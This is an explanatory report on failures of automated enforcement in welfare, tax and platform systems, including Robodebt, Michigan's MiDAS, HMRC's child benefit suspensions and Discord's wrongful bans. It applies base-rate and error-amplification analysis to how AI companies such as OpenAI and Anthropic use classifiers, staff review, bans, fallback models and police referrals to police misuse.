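# Failures of automated enforcement and what they imply for policing AI misuse

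## Automated enforcement and how AI companies police misuse

Automated enforcement uses software to detect suspected rule-breaking and to impose or prepare a penalty. Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and social media platforms rely on it, mostly because they handle far more cases than their staff could read. A program compares records or scans messages, picks out the ones that look wrong, and either triggers a penalty directly or refers the case to an official. The companies that run AI chatbots now work in much the same way for misuse policing, which means detecting and acting against people who use AI systems for dangerous or forbidden ends. They block requests, close accounts and sometimes report a person to the police.

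Governments have used automated enforcement for longer than AI companies have, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst results. In Australia, a Royal Commission reported in 2023 on Robodebt, a scheme that raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. In Michigan, the state's Auditor General in 2016 audited MiDAS, the computer system the unemployment agency used to look for fraud, and the agency later reviewed its own fraud findings. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 on the tax authority's pursuit of parents who had claimed childcare benefit. In all three places, the state had demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it.

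AI companies differ from benefits agencies, so how much of the public record on automated enforcement applies to chatbots depends on where the two are similar. Those similarities are easier to judge when both are described using the same set of stages.

### Five stages, two people

Enforcement has five stages: a signal, a threshold, a decision, a sanction and a challenge. Two invented people serve as examples. Joan works irregular shifts in a warehouse and receives partial unemployment benefits. Daniel is writing a crime novel in which a nurse poisons her patients, and he uses a chatbot to check his medical facts.

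The signal is the information from which software infers that something may be wrong. For Joan, it is a mismatch between the income she declared and the wages that employers reported to the tax office. Her agency's program finds that the employers' total for March is $600 higher, but only because a shop she left in January filed her last wages late and under the wrong month. For Daniel, the signal is a score from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes (here permitted and suspect). The classifier scores each of his messages for resemblance to forbidden material, and the scores are high because he has asked how hospitals lock up their drugs and how soon a pathologist would suspect poisoning.

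A flag is an automated signal that a person, account or request may be breaking a rule, not a finding that they have. The threshold is the level at which a difference or score triggers a flag, and somebody has to choose it. Joan's agency ignores differences under $500, and Daniel's chatbot company flags any score above 0.8. Neither number is a fact about Joan or Daniel, and if the thresholds had been slightly higher, neither of them would have been flagged.

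The next step is to decide whether the person broke the rule. An official at Joan's agency could phone the shop and clear the matter up in ten minutes. If the program instead sends her a demand without anyone reviewing the case, the agency has in effect decided every claimant's case on the day it set the threshold.

The sanction is what the enforcer then does to the person. Joan gets a letter demanding $600 back plus a penalty, and the agency deducts instalments from her next payments. Daniel may get a worse answer, lose his account, or be visited by a police officer. Either of them can then mount a challenge, which is an attempt to have the decision corrected. Joan needs a payslip from a shop that may have closed, and Daniel needs to explain his novel to someone at a company whose staff he has never spoken to.

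A payslip would settle Joan's case by showing what she earned in March. Daniel's case depends on what he intends to do, which no record can prove, although anyone who read his manuscript would have little doubt. Months may pass between Joan's wages and her letter, while a chatbot company can flag Daniel's request and impose a sanction before the reply appears on his screen.

### Counting the errors

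Joan and Daniel are both false positives, innocent cases that a system flags. A false negative is a guilty or dangerous case that the system does not flag, or that it flags but a reviewer clears. Suppose an agency runs its program on 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have broken the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Did not break the rules | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
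| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly violations, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly violations, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The other 36% of the people flagged (45 out of 125) are innocent, and an official who opens a flagged file needs this figure. People often confuse it with the share of innocent claimants who are flagged, which is only 5% (45 out of 900).

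Lowering the threshold catches more rule-breakers but also flags more innocent people. If the agency lowered it enough to catch 95 of the 100 rule-breakers, false positives might rise from 45 to 180, and precision would then fall to about 35%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed rule-breaker does and what the agency does to the people it flags. Some of the 45 people wrongly flagged will complain, but the 20 rule-breakers the program missed have every reason to keep quiet. An enforcer therefore tends to learn of a false negative late, and if the offence is violent, it may learn of it only after someone has been hurt.

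### OpenAI: flags, staff review and referral

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its process mainly in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement of 28 April on violence and threats. Several kinds of detector check what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files, and blocklists flag listed items whenever they appear. Outsiders and other users can also send in reports.

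A single message often provides little evidence. According to OpenAI, some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several, and the company has been training ChatGPT to recognise such patterns. This could help or hurt someone like Daniel. Thirty questions about poisoning in a month look more suspicious than one, but they look much less suspicious when interleaved with draft chapters.

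Once the software has flagged an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in context, looking at the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI's reason for this step is that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can find a violation, find signs that the user may carry out an act of violence, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. Daniel's case would ideally be dismissed. But if a reviewer mistakes a real plan for fiction and dismisses it, a correct flag becomes a false negative.

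When staff find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts, and take steps to stop that person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI also uses bans against very different kinds of misuse. Its threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The account's activity exposed a large covert influence operation, and the ban followed an investigation of an organised campaign rather than a high score on a single message.

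OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a general policy page updated on 4 May 2026, is worded more loosely than the statement on violence from six days earlier. Under the April statement, trained personnel assess flagged cases. Under the May page, the team "may review flagged content", the company "may notify" the user with details and reasons, and after an appeal it "may reassess". The only firm commitment among these steps is that OpenAI will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. The difference could be due to scope, since the May page covers everything from forum posts to search results and nobody would expect an investigator to study each removed post. Still, a user could not tell from the two documents whether a human had looked at her case.

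The May page also lists milder measures: warnings, limits on sharing content, reduced visibility for the custom chatbots that users build, and removal of forum posts. When choosing among these measures, OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. According to an OpenAI help page, users may lose their accounts if they do not act on a warning in the time allowed or do not complete an identity check the company has requested.

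Reviewers escalate a small share of cases, those with indicators of serious real-world harm, to a deeper investigation that rates the level of risk against structured criteria. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. This is a referral, a company's report of a user to the police or another authority, and legislators have proposed to make some referrals compulsory. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are deliberately flexible, because a user who plans an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. This flexibility should help the company miss fewer dangerous people, but it also lets staff refer someone whose conversations contain no explicit plan. The accuracy of those referrals depends on judgement that outsiders cannot check. Neither of OpenAI's documents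 gives the number of flags, the share that reviewers dismiss, or the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot fill in even the first column of the table above for ChatGPT.

### Anthropic: classifiers and the fallback

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, relies heavily on a faster and milder kind of enforcement. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model but differ in the safeguards around it, so for a Fable user the enforcement system is part of the product.

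The central safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model. Anthropic said at launch that they screen for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a rival). When a classifier flags a request, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice of the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

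Of the five stages, the decision has almost entirely merged with the threshold. No member of staff looks at the request before the sanction takes effect, and nobody could, because the user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic's announcements invite general feedback but do not mention an appeal against a single fallback. This process would be alarming for debt notices, but it is much easier to defend when the sanction is a somewhat weaker answer from a model that is still very good, provided that users know when it happens. The launch did not fully meet that condition. A day later, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company was withdrawing other limits that it had not shown to users.

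Anthropic also uses slower methods, such as analysing patterns of misuse after the fact. For this purpose, it announced at the launch that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, log every instance of human access, and then delete the data in almost all cases. Its stated aims included finding attacks spread over many requests and identifying false positives. The company also closes accounts. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* quotes the company's own figure of 1.45 million closures in the second half of 2025.

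### The safety margin

Every classifier flags some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones, and Anthropic has chosen to make the first error more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately tunes its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are likely to be harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request therefore "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. This stops more harmless requests but lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When it restored the model on 1 July, after a suspension under US export controls, it had also added a cybersecurity classifier that, by its own account, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

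Joan's flag is an accident, and her agency would presumably want to correct it. A request that falls in the safety margin is also a false positive, but one the company foresaw and accepted in order to miss fewer dangerous requests. It is therefore not quite enough to complain that the classifier made a mistake, and a critic would have to argue that the margin is too wide for the danger.

In a later post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divided requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the company intends to block all of them. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a client's systems with permission to find weak points. Although this is routine security work, Anthropic intends to block it until it can better tell who is asking. Low-risk dual uses tend to be defensive,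 such as finding flaws that other widely available models can already find. Many of these requests get through, but the company still blocks a large fraction, and most of its safety margin is in this class. Benign uses, such as debugging or studying for a professional certificate, should pass, and any blocks on them are probably false positives.

Anthropic judges whether a block is a false positive by the content of the request, whereas the term ordinarily means that an innocent person was flagged. If the classifier stops a penetration tester who has her client's written permission, it is working as designed, and Anthropic does not count the block as an error even though she has done nothing wrong. A benefits inquiry would certainly count her, so any comparison of its figures with Anthropic's has to allow for this difference.

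### The biology block of June 2026

The margin was widest in biology. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would fall back on "most" requests related to biology and chemistry. In August it went further, saying it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

Until then the company had blocked only a narrow selection of queries related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated systems built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained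 them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Misuse is also hard to police because harmful research can look like beneficial research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. A malicious researcher can exploit this similarity, and a classifier given only the request has little evidence to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

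Anthropic defends the broad block by comparing harms. A wrongly blocked biologist has to use a weaker but still capable model, while a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic also says the realistic alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would have left biologists no better off and everyone else worse off. This is a fairly strong argument for moving users to a fallback model, but it depends on the sanction being mild and would not justify closing the account of everyone who asked about a virus. It also assumes that the block is temporary, which has been true for only some users.

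The August update was meant to narrow the block. Anthropic trains its classifiers using a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that separates safeguarded content from permitted content. Staff rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, took comments from internal and outside experts, generated new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolbook biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, so Daniel, who treats poisoned patients, may well have noticed no change. Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

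An 85% cut is large, but the June classifier stopped nearly everything. If 1,000 biology requests triggered a fallback under that classifier, about 150 of them still would. The figure also covers only one kind of error. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no rate for the dangerous requests the classifier misses. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much, if any, came from a more permissive threshold.

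### Later figures, and what they measure

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, states that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medical questions. The August post had applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, since research queries in the life sciences still went to the Opus models.

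In announcing Fable 5.1, the company also said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Elsewhere in the announcement it describes this as 60% fewer false positives, and adds that the fall is partly due to a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not build the means to exploit them. Requests that the old rule forbade and the new one allows will stop producing flags even if the classifier is no more accurate. The 60% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the software can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

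The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it keeps strong safeguards in both fields, and organisations with a beneficial purpose can apply for the less restricted Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. Professional biologists therefore still had to pass the company's vetting to get full access five months after the original launch.

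At the June launch, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or network security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the June model, puts the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a standard exam of graduate-level science questions, at 93.18%, or 55.56% when blocked answers are counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of these harmless questions. The overall rate of false positives can be low even if it is very high for the minority of users whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

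The fallback seems to give the user somewhat worse results. In the same article, on a test of longer practical tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were different and perhaps harder, so the gap is only a rough guide to the fallback's effect.

A wide margin can't prevent false negatives in traffic that never passes through a classifier. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic risk report disclosing that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The classifiers would have missed any harmful requests in those exchanges, wherever the threshold was set.

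### Ranking the sanctions

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. The table below ranks the sanctions in both fields from mildest to most severe, based on how much each affects the person's life outside the service and how hard it is to undo.

| Level | Sanction | What the person loses | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked or diverted request | One answer, or some of its quality | Very little; the account is untouched |
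| 2 | Warning or partial restriction | A feature, or a clean record with the company | The company lifts it |
| 3 | Account ban | The whole service, often under any other account too | A successful appeal |
| 4 | Debt, penalty or stopped benefit | Money, sometimes for rent and food | Cancellation and repayment, perhaps after a legal fight |
| 5 | Referral to the police | Privacy, and possibly liberty | Nobody can fully withdraw a report once officers have acted on it |

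Parts of this ranking are debatable. A ban may harm a programmer more than a small debt harms a claimant with savings, and a debt that burdens a family for years does more damage than a police visit that ends at the door. Referral to the police ranks highest because of how severe its worst outcomes can be, and because the company can't control what the police do after receiving its report.

According to the companies, humans do more of the work at higher levels. At Anthropic, a classifier imposes fallbacks without human review. At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account before the company bans it for violence, and the company makes a referral only after a deeper investigation, consulting outside experts in difficult cases. Joan's debt, at level 4, is more severe than anything that could happen to Daniel except a referral, and nobody reviews it in her agency's fully automated version.

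Parental notification does not fit the ranking well. In rare cases, when its systems and human reviewers see possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. The teenager has broken no rule and the notice is meant to help, but like a referral, it discloses a private matter to someone outside the service, and OpenAI cannot undo the disclosure if it was a mistake.

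## Error amplification: one fault repeated across thousands of cases

Error amplification is the repetition of one fault in a rule, dataset or program across every case it touches. Joan's false flag began when a shop filed her wages late, a mistake that may have affected a few of her former colleagues but could not have affected anyone who had worked elsewhere. A fault in her agency's own program would affect every claimant whose records fitted the same pattern.

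Repeating one fault across many cases is a different problem from making many unrelated mistakes, even if the average number of errors is the same. Two agencies might each decide 10,000 cases a year and get an average of 500 wrong over the long run. In the first, officials decide cases by hand and make unrelated mistakes in 5% of them. In 19 years out of 20, their total will fall between about 457 and 543. The second agency uses a program that makes no errors in most years, but in one year out of 20 it has a fault that makes every decision wrong. This agency may harm nobody for a decade and then harm 10,000 people in a single year. Its errors are correlated, meaning that if one decision is wrong, the others probably are too.

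Correlated errors are easier to correct than independent ones, provided that somebody looks for them. An inspector who traces a wrong decision to a fault in the program has explained all the others like it, whereas she learns very little about the next file from finding one tired official's slip. If a fault causes 30% of an agency's flags, a random sample of just ten flagged files has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one that it caused. She does have to compare the files with outside evidence, such as payslips, because running the program again would repeat the error. She also has to find out why a file is wrong, because an official who corrects only that file leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

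A shared fault can also produce false negatives, as may have happened while Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for its contractors' chats. Such faults can last longer because nobody complains about them.

### The averaging fault

One of the best-documented shared faults is an averaging error. Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing for the next 13. While out of work, he claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. His employer reports $26,000 for the year to the tax office. The benefits agency has only this total, so its program divides it by 26 and treats him as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight.

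| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings assigned by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Error per fortnight | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |

The two errors cancel out over the year, which is why the total looks right, but the agency checks only the fortnights in which he claimed. In each of those 13 fortnights, the program finds $1,000 of undeclared income that did not exist, for a total of $13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, the program will calculate an overpayment of $400 a fortnight and a debt of $5,200, although he owes nothing.

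Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year, but the error grows as earnings become more uneven. People who claim unemployment benefit have nearly always had uneven earnings, since they have usually just lost a job, so the rule fails for the group the agency applies it to. Honesty does not protect them either, since the man's truthful declaration of zero created the mismatch. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts with this calculation, and Michigan's unemployment agency used a version of it to find fraud.

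### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, it decided fraud cases without human involvement, some over claims dating back to 2007.

The system first compared what employers had reported with what claimants had declared. If the two differed, it flagged the file as possible misrepresentation and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to return within ten days, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the text of a federal court ruling. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Certain answers, or a failure to return the form, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty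 of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

This process had at least two faults shared across cases. The first was averaging wages over a quarter, which Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes as "income-spreading". A woman who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost her job would have $6,500 of wages for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she would be recorded as earning $500 in each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing and claimed benefit.

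The second fault was missing data. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology, used judges' decisions and internal records to show that MiDAS often could not read documents the agency already had. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported that he had quit his job in August 2013, but MiDAS still found him guilty of fraud. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and attributed it to a "glitch" in the new system. Nathan Gazza faxed in his form, but the agency's fax software stored it where MiDAS could not read it. Anyone else who faxed a form ran the same risk.

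Missing data could also benefit a claimant at first. When Gregory Saltzman opened a new claim in October 2013, the system failed to detect that he had not met the requirement to register for work, and the agency paid him for months. It later accused him of fraud over those payments, but a judge overturned the finding. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had a problem importing data, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its errors came from this fault.

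### The two groups of Michigan cases

The system produced 53,633 fraud flags between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone. It upheld 1,462 of the fraud findings and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017), an error rate of 93%. That rate applies only to the 22,427 reviewed cases, not to all 53,633, because staff had worked on many of the others.

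The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the remaining cases, about 28,000, separately. The computer had flagged these too, but they had "later included involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant" (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. It published final totals for both groups in August.

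| | Decided by computer alone | Flagged by computer, then handled by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results | 22,427 reviewed, 93% reversed | 14,454 reviewed, 47.5% reversed |
| Final totals, August 2017 | 40,195 reviewed, 85% reversed | 22,589 reviewed, 44% reversed |

The final totals come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 cases that claimants had not appealed and exclude 4,955 already resolved on appeal. The announcement does not explain why the computer-only group had grown considerably since the earlier count while the staff group had shrunk from about 28,000, so the two rows of the table may divide the cases somewhat differently. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports 43,928 reversals across both groups.

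A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may have owed the original sum, though not the penalty. In the other cases, the wages an employer had reported for the quarter had been earned in weeks outside the claim. The share of people who owed nothing was therefore lower than the 85% of fraud findings that were reversed on review.

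The gap between 85% and 44% is weak evidence of how much staff help. Nobody assigned cases to the computer or to investigators at random, and the cases probably differed from the start. Staff cases involved contact with the claimant, whereas in computer-only cases a failure to reply was enough for a fraud finding, and some of those claimants must never have seen the questionnaire. Some of the gap may come from hearing the claimant's side, regardless of whether a person or the computer made the decision.

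The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in the staff group, as of May, to averaging quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Another 15% came from new information the agency obtained by contacting the claimant. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

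By these figures, averaging accounted for about 4,950 of the 14,454 reviewed findings, or 34%. Without those, the reversal rate would have been about 13%, assuming that none of them would have failed for another reason. A person had been involved in every case, but staff who apply a faulty rule repeat the fault much as a program does, only more slowly. Some of the 4,950 may have involved real fraud, however, because the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, and employers often did not.

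### Child benefit and the missing return flights

In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began suspending child benefit for parents whose travel records suggested they had moved abroad. The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline passenger data and sent HMRC those who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or longer. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes flaws in the records. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so the data could include trips that were cancelled at the last moment. The data covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry, or landed in Dublin and drove into Northern Ireland, appeared never to have returned.

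HMRC knew the records were incomplete. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked each person against the payroll tax system and dropped anyone who still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 people, except a few it had excluded for other reasons, and judged 61% of them ineligible.

For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The period that the Home Office searched also grew from 12 months to five years. Nobody at HMRC had planned this change, and at first nobody noticed it. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and missed it because of a serious illness. HMRC's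 letter arrived two years later. Under the pilot's 12-month window, her booking would have been too old to count.

By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave the latest figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 2 September 2026. About 14,400 of the claimants had turned out to be eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, with around 100 cases still open. The exercise saved about £60 million. A National Audit Office press release gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored after a late payroll check.

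Travel records were therefore a useful but incomplete signal, and the harm was greatest where they were least complete. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. In the rest of the UK, about 60% of those investigated were eligible. The same program and threshold had a precision of about 10% in Northern Ireland and 40% elsewhere, a difference that a UK-wide average would have hidden.

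Early results understated how many claimants were ineligible. At the end of November 2025 HMRC had closed 11,800 cases and found only 8% of those claimants ineligible, because people who had a job or could answer quickly cleared their names first. By February the figure was 41%. The count of 14,400 eligible claimants may also be slightly too high. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence.

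HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, since a member of staff carried out each suspension. The process still counts as automated enforcement here, because software picked out the suspects and prepared the penalty. The staff who suspended payments had not yet looked at the payroll records, so they had little to check the travel data against.

### The Discord bans

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and early July 2026, and about 200 more over one weekend in July. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, the flags were set off by pictures with grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft. One user reported a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot.

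Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags those that look similar. This can catch altered copies that an exact fingerprint would miss, but it also catches some innocent pictures. Discord had planned for such mistakes. According to its statement, quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, a flag was supposed to pause the user's uploads until a staff member had looked at the image, but a bug caused the user to be banned instead.

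The same bug stopped the ban from lifting. GMX quotes Discord's admission that bans "just stayed in place" even when staff had reviewed and cleared the accounts. The reviewers had apparently made the right decision in case after case, but the system did not carry it out. A better classifier or a more careful reviewer would not have fixed that fault. Discord said that it had restored every affected account, although other users disputed this in a note attached to its post.

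### What lets a fault spread

Somebody could have found the faults in all of these systems in an afternoon with a few dozen files. The simplest way is a pilot in which the agency runs the program on old cases it has already settled correctly and counts the mistakes. For averaging, a handful of claimants with weekly payslips would have been enough. HMRC did run a pilot and got good results, but then it changed the process. The 61% from 2024 came from a system with a payroll check and a 12-month window, so it was much weaker evidence about a system with neither. A pilot can also miss a fault that affects a small group. If Northern Ireland's share of enquiries was the same in the pilot as in the rollout, it would have accounted for only about 125 of the 3,656, too few to shift the overall result but enough to notice if anyone had counted them separately.

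A fault affects more people when an agency imposes sanctions faster than it learns whether earlier ones were correct. HMRC's letters gave people a month to send evidence. When HMRC increased the pace in mid-September 2025, it had opened about 2,000 enquiries and closed only about 240. Over the next four weeks it opened 11,600 more, before the first people in that batch had reached their deadline. Phone calls, press reports and letters from MPs had made the problem clear by mid-October, yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, its highest weekly total, before it stopped. When it resumed in March 2026, it opened only 50 a week at first and no longer suspended payments at the outset.

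Michigan's feedback was far slower, because it came mostly through appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge began growing before MiDAS started and peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Judges could identify the data fault as early as April 2014, but they ruled on one claimant at a time, and the agency kept issuing automatic findings for another 15 months.

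A fault can look like success when it brings in money or helps meet a target. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Even without corruption, a manager who expects a new system to catch more fraud will probably take a surge in findings as a sign that it works, and will have little reason to open the files. HMRC had forecast savings of £128 million in the first year from about 20,500 ineligible claims. It tracked losses prevented and the number of claimants who had broken the rules, but had no direct measure of how the exercise affected the people it contacted.

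Discord had no such incentive, since a banned user brings in no money, yet its fault lasted about two months. By Dellinger's account, the problem got the company's attention only after the weekend in which it banned the last 200 accounts, having already banned about 8,200 others.

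## False alarms when the offence is rare

Discord could fix its bug, and Michigan could have stopped averaging wages, but many false positives don't come from a fault that can be fixed. A detector can work as its makers intended, on complete and correct data, and still flag far more innocent people than guilty ones when the offence is rare, because even a tiny share of a very large innocent population is a lot of people.

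### From base rate to precision

Precision depends on three quantities: the base rate (b), the share of violators that the detector flags, or detection rate (d), and the share of innocent people that it flags, or false positive rate (f). A population of N people contains Nb violators, and the detector flags Nbd of them. It also flags N(1 − b)f of the innocent. Precision is the violators' share of these flags, so N cancels out:

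precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Joan's agency has a base rate of 10%, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, so the formula gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or the 64% found earlier. The next table applies the formula to a much better detector, which catches 90% of violators and flags 0.1% of innocent people.

| Base rate | Precision | Innocent people per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
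| 1 in 10 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 526 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 917 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 991 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 999 |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. Once the base rate falls below the false positive rate, most flags are wrong, and each further tenfold drop in the base rate cuts precision roughly tenfold.

### One user in a million

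Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning serious violence. These numbers are hypothetical, and the true base rate is unknown. The detector flags 1,080 of the planners and misses 120. It also flags 0.1% of the other users, which is about 1.2 million people. Precision is therefore about 0.09%, meaning that roughly one in 1,100 flagged users is planning serious violence.

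Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when the offence is rare. This detector classifies 99.9% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9999% of them.

A flagged user is about 900 times as likely to be a planner as a user picked at random. That is a good reason to take a quick second look, but not nearly enough to justify a ban, let alone a referral to the police.

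The result does not depend much on the invented base rate. If planners were ten times as common, more than 99% of flagged users would still be innocent. The example may understate the problem, because it assumes each user is checked only once. If the detector had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent user every month, it would flag about 1.2% of them over a year, or 14 million people.

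For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag as many planners as innocent users, so that f = bd / (1 − b). Here that is 0.00009%, or one innocent user in about 1.1 million, about 1,100 times stricter than the 0.1% in the example. It would also be hard to prove that a detector met this standard. To be 95% confident, a company would have to run it on about 3.3 million innocent users without a single false flag, and would need some way of knowing that all of them were innocent.

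### What a second check adds

Suppose a second check, by another program or a person, keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, 972 planners and about 12,000 innocent users remain flagged. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%, but the second check misses another 108 planners, bringing the total missed to 228.

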